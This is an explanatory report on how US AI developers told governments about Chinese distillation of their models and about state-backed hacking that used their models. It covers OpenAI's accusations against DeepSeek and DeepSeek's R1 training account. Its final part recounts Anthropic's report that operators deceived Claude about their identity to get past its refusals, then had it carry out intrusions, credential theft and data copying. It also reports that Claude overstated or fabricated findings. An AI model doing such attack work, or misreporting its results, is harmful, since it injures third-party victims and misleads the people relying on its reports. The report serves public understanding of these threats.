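# Disclosure of foreign capability extraction and misuse of AI models to governments

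## What capability extraction is and how governments hear of it

Capability extraction means training an AI model on the outputs of a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use. It uses a technique called distillation, which is common and lawful when the owner of the stronger model agrees. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Since early 2025, US developers, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have complained to the US government that Chinese companies were distilling their models without permission. These developers have also reported a different problem, that foreign state-backed groups were using the models for spying and hacking.

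Both kinds of report start from records that only the developer holds. A developer that sells access to a model can see which account sent each prompt, when, from what network address and on whose credit card. It has to judge whether a pattern in the traffic amounts to extraction or misuse, work out who is behind it, and decide whether to tell a government. A government informed this way receives what the company has selected from its own logs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an article that argues for penalties against the Chinese laboratories, concedes that the debate had until then rested on disclosures by the firms that the laboratories had targeted.

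### How distillation works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, supplies material, and a weaker model, the student, adjusts its parameters to fit it.

In the original form the student gets all of the teacher's probabilities. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the teacher puts 90 percent on "Canberra", 8 percent on "Sydney" and next to nothing on "banana". An answer key would give the student "Canberra" and no more. The full set of probabilities also carries the information that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than banana, and this is the kind of information that, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation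 Defense?*, point out, a single correct label throws away. At each position the student minimises

$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary, *p_T* is the teacher's probability for a token and *p_S* the student's. The sum is at its lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A competitor can rarely do this from outside. It reaches the teacher through an API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model and receives answers, and the API mostly returns text. Many developers used to return some token probabilities as well and have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to Libon and colleagues. So the distiller makes do with the text. It writes or collects prompts that cover the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. Diao,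 Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, write the student's loss as an average over all the stored pairs of prompt and answer. For a language model it comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(x_{i,t}\mid q_i,\,x_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here *q_i* is the *i*-th prompt, *x_i* the teacher's answer to it, *t* the position within the answer, *N* the number of pairs and *θ* the student's parameters. Each token in the teacher's answers carries a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability the student assigned to that token given everything before it. The penalty is about 0.1 for a token the student gave 90 percent and about 4.6 for one it gave 1 percent. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total penalty.

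The text is a noisy substitute for the full probabilities. If the teacher picks its tokens in proportion to its own probabilities, the penalty on the text averages out over enough answers to the penalty on the full set, so distillers want many answers. In the analysis by Diao and colleagues, the bound on the gap between the student's loss on the stored answers and its loss on fresh ones shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of exchanges (an exchange is one prompt and its answer), so halving the bound takes four times as many. The bound is the same whether the exchanges come from one account or a thousand, but spreading them out makes detection harder, because one account that sends 100,000 prompts stands out and a thousand accounts that send a hundred each do not. This is why accusations of extraction rely heavily on evidence that links accounts to one another, and why distillers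 buy through proxy services, which resell access through many accounts and so hide the real user.

A teacher can also serve as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the distiller sends them to the teacher with a scoring rubric, and the teacher returns marks. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, then raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Formally, the training maximises the average of *r(q, x)*, the teacher's mark for the student's answer *x* to question *q*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists rubric-based grading among the traffic that the company found. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026) defines distillation as one model's evaluation of another's answers, which is much narrower than what engineers mean by the word.

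The teacher model can also write the tasks that the student model trains on. Reinforcement learning needs many problems, preferably with a way to check solutions, such as programming tasks that come with tests. Anthropic names generating tens of thousands of unique tasks as one of the two main aims of the campaigns it detected; the other was collecting good answers to train on directly. A student trained on tasks the teacher wrote, or on the teacher's grading of its answers, never has to copy the teacher's text. In these cases, extraction is harder to detect by comparing the two models' writing, and it is less clear how much of the student's skill came from the teacher.

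The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 42, a student model trained on the answer alone has only a couple of tokens to predict and no hint of how to reach them. A trace of three thousand tokens gives it three thousand predictions to learn from, which cover the choice of method, how to break the problem into parts and the checks along the way. Libon and colleagues note that students of strong reasoning models can do well on mathematics and coding tests at a fraction of the usual training cost. Developers have responded by hiding the traces. OpenAI, for example, shows customers of its o-series models only a summary. Distillers then try to recover the reasoning in other ways. Anthropic describes cases in which they prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished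 answer and write it out.

In capability extraction, a distiller queries a model as a customer, often under a false name, and uses the answers to train its own model on its own chips. The result is an approximation of the original, likely to be best at the skills the distiller asked about. This differs from stealing the model itself, though people often conflate the two (the main bill on extraction in the US House of Representatives has "Model Theft" in its title). Stealing a model means copying the file of its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Whoever has that file has the entire model and can run it the same day, but getting it takes a break-in or an insider.

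In misuse for hacking, unlike extraction, the foreign group wants to use the output immediately, for example as code for breaking into a company's network. The victim is a third party who may not know of the attack, and a report can let them fix the vulnerability. In an extraction case, the company making the report is the most clearly harmed, which is a reason to read its evidence more carefully but hardly a reason to dismiss it. Anthropic connects the two by arguing that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so extraction now will contribute to cyberattacks and surveillance later. That may be right, but it is a forecast about what other people will build and how they will use it, which server logs cannot prove even when they prove extraction.

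### Who may use US models

An accusation of extraction usually has two parts: that the customer trained a competing model, and that the customer should not have had access in the first place. The second part depends on company rules, which differ.

OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports its API, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts elsewhere. The list includes Taiwan and Singapore but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Despite the list, and although China blocked ChatGPT, Chinese developers could for some time still reach OpenAI's models through the API. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that the company took stricter measures against traffic from unsupported places from 9 July 2024. OpenAI gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access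 in China*.

Anthropic likewise sells no access to Claude in China, citing national security. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from places like China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation that such companies own by more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Anthropic said that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad are still subject to that pressure. It also said that subsidiaries could use Claude to build things that end up serving the Chinese military, and to advance their own AI development "through techniques like distillation" and compete with US companies around the world. Anthropic therefore stated a commercial motive alongside the security one from the start. Free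 Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) put the revenue lost because of the rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI and Google did not follow. In July 2026, both companies confirmed that they supplied advanced models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, according to a *Financial Times* investigation recounted in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it lets Chinese-owned organisations use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, and does not refuse a company solely because of its origin, according to *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation. Google serves customers in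 Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and admitted that geographical limits alone are easy to get around. OpenAI's position is arguably the more practical of the two, since a known customer in Singapore is easier to watch than an anonymous one behind a proxy. But OpenAI also said that it had cut off users linked to Alibaba the previous month on suspicion of distillation.

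Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their wording in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force from 12 November, mostly clarifies existing rules. Russian media took it for a new ban, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) corrected them by showing that the lists of supported countries from May and November were identical. According to Meduza, the rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that, from 20 November, services that pass users through to OpenAI's models need its approval and must look into suspected misuse. Building a model into an app's own features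 does not by itself require approval.

These are all private rules. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Chinese firms that get around Anthropic's ban reportedly break its terms of service but neither US nor Chinese law. The terms also offer little remedy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar a customer from using the service to train competing models, or reselling it without approval. But they also give a compliant customer ownership of the outputs, send disputes to arbitration, exclude claims for lost profits and, on their face, cap most liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A developer could win against a distiller that had signed up under its own name and still recover only roughly what the distiller had already spent. In practice, the developer can close accounts,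 which the distiller replaces, or seek help from someone with more power, such as a government.

### What the US government can do

The US government has heavier instruments, although it designed none of the following four with API traffic in mind.

Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons. The controls that matter most for AI cover chips. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency within the Commerce Department, has required licences to export chips above set performance levels to China, and it has revised the thresholds and the licensing policy several times. Anthropic has long supported these controls and argues that extraction strengthens the case for them. It says that observers wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls fail, when much of that progress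 comes from American models, and that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips. But if distillation delivers a capability at a fraction of the normal cost, a laboratory with few chips can do more with them, which makes the controls less effective. Both effects can be real at once. Which is larger depends on how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from extraction, a factual question whose answer Anthropic's argument assumes.

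The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of named foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which the department usually refuses. The End-User Review Committee, made up of several agencies, adds names by majority vote. The evidence behind a listing is often classified, which Just Security says makes listings hard to overturn in court but opaque to the public. Listing a Chinese AI laboratory would also burden American firms, because cloud companies and API resellers would have to screen their customers for the laboratory and its affiliates. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, known as "1260H", of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on it, but being on that list does not by itself stop a sale. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the July 2026 sales in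 Singapore were legal because the export controls of the time targeted particular entities and locations rather than the technology, and Singapore was not a restricted location.

In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department informs one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, destination or customer, without issuing a general rule. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, with no public notice or comment period, which makes the letter the department's fastest tool and the hardest for outsiders to follow. In August 2022 the US government used this power to halt the chip maker Nvidia's unlicensed sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before the general chip rule appeared. The public learned of it because Nvidia told its investors.

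Sanctions under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) go furthest. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the law allows the government to freeze a foreign party's property within US reach and forbid Americans to deal with it, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. An Entity List entry restricts what a Chinese laboratory can receive from the United States, while full blocking sanctions would also cover payments, hosting and licences. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving up to these sanctions if the campaigns continue. It acknowledges that many American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that it is unclear how sanctions on the developer would affect those firms.

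### How a report reaches a government

The most visible way for governments to hear of capability extraction is a public post. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published one that named three Chinese laboratories, and said it was publishing to make the evidence available "to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The accused can read such a post and answer it. But Anthropic published only totals, examples and kinds of evidence, without the underlying records, so outside readers can judge whether the account is consistent but cannot check whether the named laboratories were responsible.

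OpenAI had written to Congress eleven days earlier. Its letter went to the House Select Committee on China, which investigates and recommends but cannot impose licence requirements or sanctions. The public learned of the letter because reporters saw a copy. According to a Bloomberg News account carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. OpenAI had raised the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the same account. A private briefing can include names, addresses and payment details that no company would publish, but outsiders cannot check its claims and may never learn that it took place. When OpenAI informed US authorities about the users with links to Alibaba in 2026, this became public only because journalists were asking about something else.

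Companies also share what they find with each other. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A second company's findings are potentially the best corroboration available because it has its own logs, but worries about antitrust law have limited how much companies share.

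In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of such attacks, and his footnotes lead back to documents like OpenAI's letter. In this way, a legislator can hear one company's claim from three or four sources without anyone adding a new observation to it.

Companies have presented their disclosures of extraction as voluntary, and Anthropic's post of February 2026 cites no obligation to report. Two laws do impose reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models, but neither fits extraction well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition as enacted includes theft of model weights that leads to death or injury,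 but does not mention distillation through an API. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and defines these by harms such as death, damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. A cyberattack carried out with a model's help could meet that definition, but a competitor's collection of answers to coding questions almost certainly would not. The model theft bill in the House would give developers a confidential channel for reporting extraction to the executive branch, but using it would also be voluntary.

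## OpenAI's reports about DeepSeek

The first extraction complaint to draw wide attention concerned DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou whose parent company is the investment firm High-Flyer. OpenAI made the complaint to the press, then privately to officials, and finally in writing to Congress. People who repeated it often treated three claims as one: that DeepSeek's staff got around OpenAI's access limits, that they collected outputs for training, and that DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, owed its performance to those outputs. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the third.

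### The accusations of 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost 18 percent of its market value, or $589 billion.

Two days later, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation. In a more carefully worded on-the-record statement, carried in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said that groups in China were trying to replicate American models and that it was "aware of and reviewing" signs of distillation. It declined to give details of its evidence (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). Bloomberg had learned that OpenAI and Microsoft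 were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers noticed people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft is the closest thing to a second observer in this case, although it was also OpenAI's largest backer.

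David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, while OpenAI itself was still reviewing indications that it had. Some journalists were unsympathetic to OpenAI. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* called it ironic that a company notorious for taking content from across the web without permission should complain of the same treatment. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's consistency, but it is irrelevant to what DeepSeek did.

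Besides warning officials in private, OpenAI made a broader argument to the government. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI described a contest between American-led AI "built on democratic principles" and authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI could easily use DeepSeek to support that argument.

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP on 16 April 2025, reports that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company, manipulates its answers to suit the CCP, and appears to use advanced American chips. It also finds it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee cited testimony from OpenAI for the distillation finding, as Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound'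 Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) notes. The committee has no API logs of its own, so "highly likely" should count largely as OpenAI's assessment with the committee's endorsement. Outside experts disagreed at the time about how DeepSeek had trained R1, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

The same day, the chairman, the Republican John Moolenaar, dropped the committee's hedge, stating in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. The Democrats' version of the same press release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely".

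The committee recommended expanding export controls, better enforcing the existing ones, and preparing for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. It also demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's chips. The complaint about API customers had become one of several arguments for restricting hardware.

### The memo of 12 February 2026

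OpenAI wrote to the same committee ten months later, in "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It made two accusations against DeepSeek's staff. Reuters quoted both in full in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. First, OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers". Such a router forwards its customers' prompts under its own account, which hides the customers much as a proxy service does. Second, OpenAI said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to query American models and collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways", meaning automatically and potentially in bulk.

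OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and activity by other organisations. According to Mahmood's (2026) summary of the memo for the committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, OpenAI had seen behaviour consistent with illicit distillation from several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and some from Russia. Distillers no longer only gathered answers to train on. They also used OpenAI's models to filter training data and to rate a model's work in place of people. OpenAI warned that copied capabilities often lose their safeguards, a concern in biology and chemistry, and complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censors answers on Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

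The memo was a policy pitch that included an accusation, and some of it had nothing to do with distillation. OpenAI reported that China had added ten times as much new electricity capacity as the United States, and that ChatGPT was growing by around ten percent a month, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Neither Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's memo nor Mahmood's testimony, which quotes the memo repeatedly, includes a figure from OpenAI for the number of accounts or exchanges, and neither identifies the dates of the activity or the models that DeepSeek queried. Mahmood used Anthropic's numbers to show the scale of extraction. Neither source explains how OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek employees. The evidence could be as strong as a payment card in an employee's name or as weak as a network address in Hangzhou.

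OpenAI's request was mild compared with its accusation. It recommended that the government work with industry "to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI declined to comment further on the memo, and that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to questions.

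OpenAI probably chose the date deliberately. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), notes that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. OpenAI told lawmakers to expect more releases around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI warns Congress China distilling AI models to catch up*. R1's release had wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value before OpenAI publicly explained how a Chinese company might have caught up so cheaply. This time, lawmakers would have OpenAI's explanation before the new model came out. They were already thinking about DeepSeek, as Moolenaar had raised Nvidia's dealings with the company in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

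### Evasion, collection and dependence

The claim that DeepSeek's staff evaded OpenAI's access limits is the easiest to believe. OpenAI does not support its API in mainland China, so an employee in Hangzhou who wanted to use it had to go through someone else. OpenAI has the logs, and DeepSeek has not publicly rebutted this charge. But evasion alone is weak evidence of purpose, since a DeepSeek engineer who used a third-party router to get help with a spreadsheet would also have evaded the limits.

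The public evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs to train on consists of OpenAI's statement about the code and the earlier observation by Microsoft's researchers. Automatic querying is not suspicious in itself, since APIs are designed for use by software. The accusation depends on OpenAI's claim that the querying was "for distillation", and OpenAI has not published what led it to that conclusion, such as a set of prompts that systematically covered the skills a new model would need. OpenAI also referred to "US AI models" in general, although its logs cover only its own models. The claim is still plausible. Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of the same practice on the basis of separate logs, and Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, judged the evidence that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models to be strong.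 Toner directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

The memo could add little to the claim that R1's performance depended on OpenAI's outputs, because that claim is about how DeepSeek built R1 in 2024. OpenAI described the methods it reported in 2026 as new, and Taipei Times described their purpose as training R1's successors. The claim also faces a practical difficulty. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so DeepSeek would have had to either reconstruct them or get the model to reveal them.

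Mahmood also told the committee that V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 builds, often identified itself as ChatGPT. He took this as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. The habit shows that ChatGPT's text got into the training data, but not how it got there. By 2024, people had pasted ChatGPT's answers into many web pages, and a model trained on those pages could learn to call itself ChatGPT even if DeepSeek had never sent OpenAI a prompt.

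### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

DeepSeek has answered mainly through its technical paper, which it first posted in January 2025 and later revised for publication in *Nature*. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, start with an experimental model called R1-Zero. They took V3-Base, the version of V3 that had learned only to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against tests, and assigned a reward. Each answer then received a score relative to the others in its group:

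$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for the *i*-th answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, or about 5.3 million answers, all written by the model being trained. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This procedure needs an answer key but doesn't need a stronger model to imitate.

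R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages. The table shows R1-Zero's scores and the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming competition. AlpacaEval gives the model ordinary requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
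|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitation of several thousand readable reasoning traces | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitation of reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and user preferences | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

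If DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning, it would most naturally have used the copies in stage 1, where a few thousand traces were enough to bring the base model to 59 percent on AIME. Guo and colleagues say these traces came from R1-Zero. They kept its correct and readable attempts, had people rewrite some in a more conversational style, used a language model to extend that style to more examples, and had V3 tidy up the result. R1-Zero's own score suggests that R1 could have reached its level in mathematics without anyone else's traces. The larger gains after R1-Zero were in programming and in answers that users like, and borrowed examples could have helped there.

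Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. But they say that they used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the final phase of pre-training. Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model already sometimes produces, and they attribute V3-Base's ability to produce them to the mathematical and programming text in its training data. Some of R1's skill may therefore come from OpenAI's models through the open web, without any breach of OpenAI's terms by DeepSeek.

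The reviewers for *Nature* pressed DeepSeek on its data. In the published exchanges, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They also added detail about the kinds of data they had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Peer review tests whether an account is coherent and complete, but it cannot establish that nothing else went into the training, because DeepSeek released R1's parameters without its training data. A commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author introduces in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, still found the disclosure opaque and the work hard to reproduce. DeepSeek has described a credible way to build R1 without OpenAI's help, but only DeepSeek can document whether it kept to that description.

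### How Congress used the memo

Moolenaar responded on the day OpenAI sent the memo, saying that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". OpenAI had written about accounts, routers and code, but the chairman addressed the claim about R1 and treated it as settled.

At the committee's hearing in April 2026, Mahmood presented the memo together with the committee's 2025 "highly likely" finding and said that independent reporting had corroborated the charge against R1. He cited an article about OpenAI's investigation of DeepSeek and Nolan's article on Sacks's statement that OpenAI had evidence, both of which relied on OpenAI. Mahmood also suggested, citing the R1 paper, that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The paper describes a few thousand samples but attributes them to R1-Zero,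 and it contains no such admission about accounts. The committee's case against R1 that spring depended on OpenAI, although federal agencies later issued their own findings on DeepSeek.

Six days later, Toner gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a more cautious assessment. She accepted that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but said it was unclear from public information how much this helped them, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She warned that some defences against distillation would also block legitimate customers, and recommended measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Her recommendations were much closer to OpenAI's requests than to the chip controls that the House committee had proposed alongside its complaint.

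## Anthropic's report of a Chinese espionage campaign

Developers began reporting foreign hackers among their users about a year before they complained of extraction. In February 2024, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft published coordinated accounts of five state-backed groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate documents, look up public information, fix code and draft phishing emails. OpenAI judged that the models gave them little they could not get from ordinary tools. It closed the accounts and then published such reports every few months. Google and Anthropic began their own series in early 2025. At that stage, people still did the hacking and used the model mostly as an assistant. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, recalled in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still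 required a ton of human work* that in March 2025 attackers were still copying text out of a chatbot to build malware.

### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. CyberScoop's article nonetheless opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least thirty organisations.

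The group had built a control program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can write software and run commands. After a human operator entered a target, the program divided the job into small tasks for several instances of Claude, which used ordinary open-source security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The instances mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. Once a person had approved the break-in, Claude gathered passwords, tried them on other systems inside the network, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. It also wrote up everything it did, so that an operation could resume days later. Anthropic found signs that the group afterwards handed its access to other teams. Claude's training should have made it refuse such work, but the operators deceived it about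 who they were and what the work was for.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Its shorter public summary adds that people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign. The percentage is imprecise because Anthropic never defines the unit of work, saying only that it inferred the figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours on a database and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. If the short times belong together and the long times belong together, people accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the time spent in these examples. These times exclude building the control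 program, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human labour. The estimate is best read as meaning that Claude did most of the hands-on steps once the system was running.

Speed was one of Anthropic's main arguments that Claude had acted autonomously. Its summary originally claimed thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even at the lower rate, a person couldn't have typed each prompt. But the rate isn't evidence of how much judgement Claude exercised, since any script can send several requests a second.

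Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is probably the easiest part of the report to believe, because it doesn't make Anthropic's product look good.

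### From the victims to Congress

Anthropic investigated for ten days after the detection, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with authorities. It did not specify which authorities, or how many of the thirty targets it contacted. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after the detection. The delay is not unreasonable for an espionage case, because victims need time to remove intruders before the intruders learn they have been noticed.

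Within two weeks, in a letter of 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify on 17 December. The committee treats the campaign as proof of what a well-resourced state group can do with commercial American AI, even when the provider has strong safeguards and responds quickly. The letter's footnotes cite only Anthropic's own report and one newspaper article about the disclosure. The letter repeats the admission about fabricated results, but also the claim that the attack was "largely executed without human intervention". The accompanying press release, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), used the milder "partially autonomous" in its headline.

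On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about the report. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they asked how the government was tracking and responding to hackers' use of AI platforms.

Amodei did not appear at the House hearing. House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) lists Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, as the company's witness. The official transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows how the central claim shifted as people repeated it. Graham told the members that the group had automated about 80 to 90 percent of the work "that previously required humans to do". This claim about labour saved is stronger than the report's, since hackers had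 long used scripts for some of the steps that Claude carried out. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction", which barely accounts for the operators who approved each break-in and checked Claude's results.

The members made fairly modest requests. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, wanted a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share data about threats and was due to expire the following month. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted a long renewal, and complained that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost hundreds of employees that year. Brecheen, a Republican, wanted agencies to share information faster with one another and with companies. Thanedar also criticized President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell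 advanced chips to China. None of the opening statements proposed licensing AI models or restricting open-weight ones.

### What the report left out

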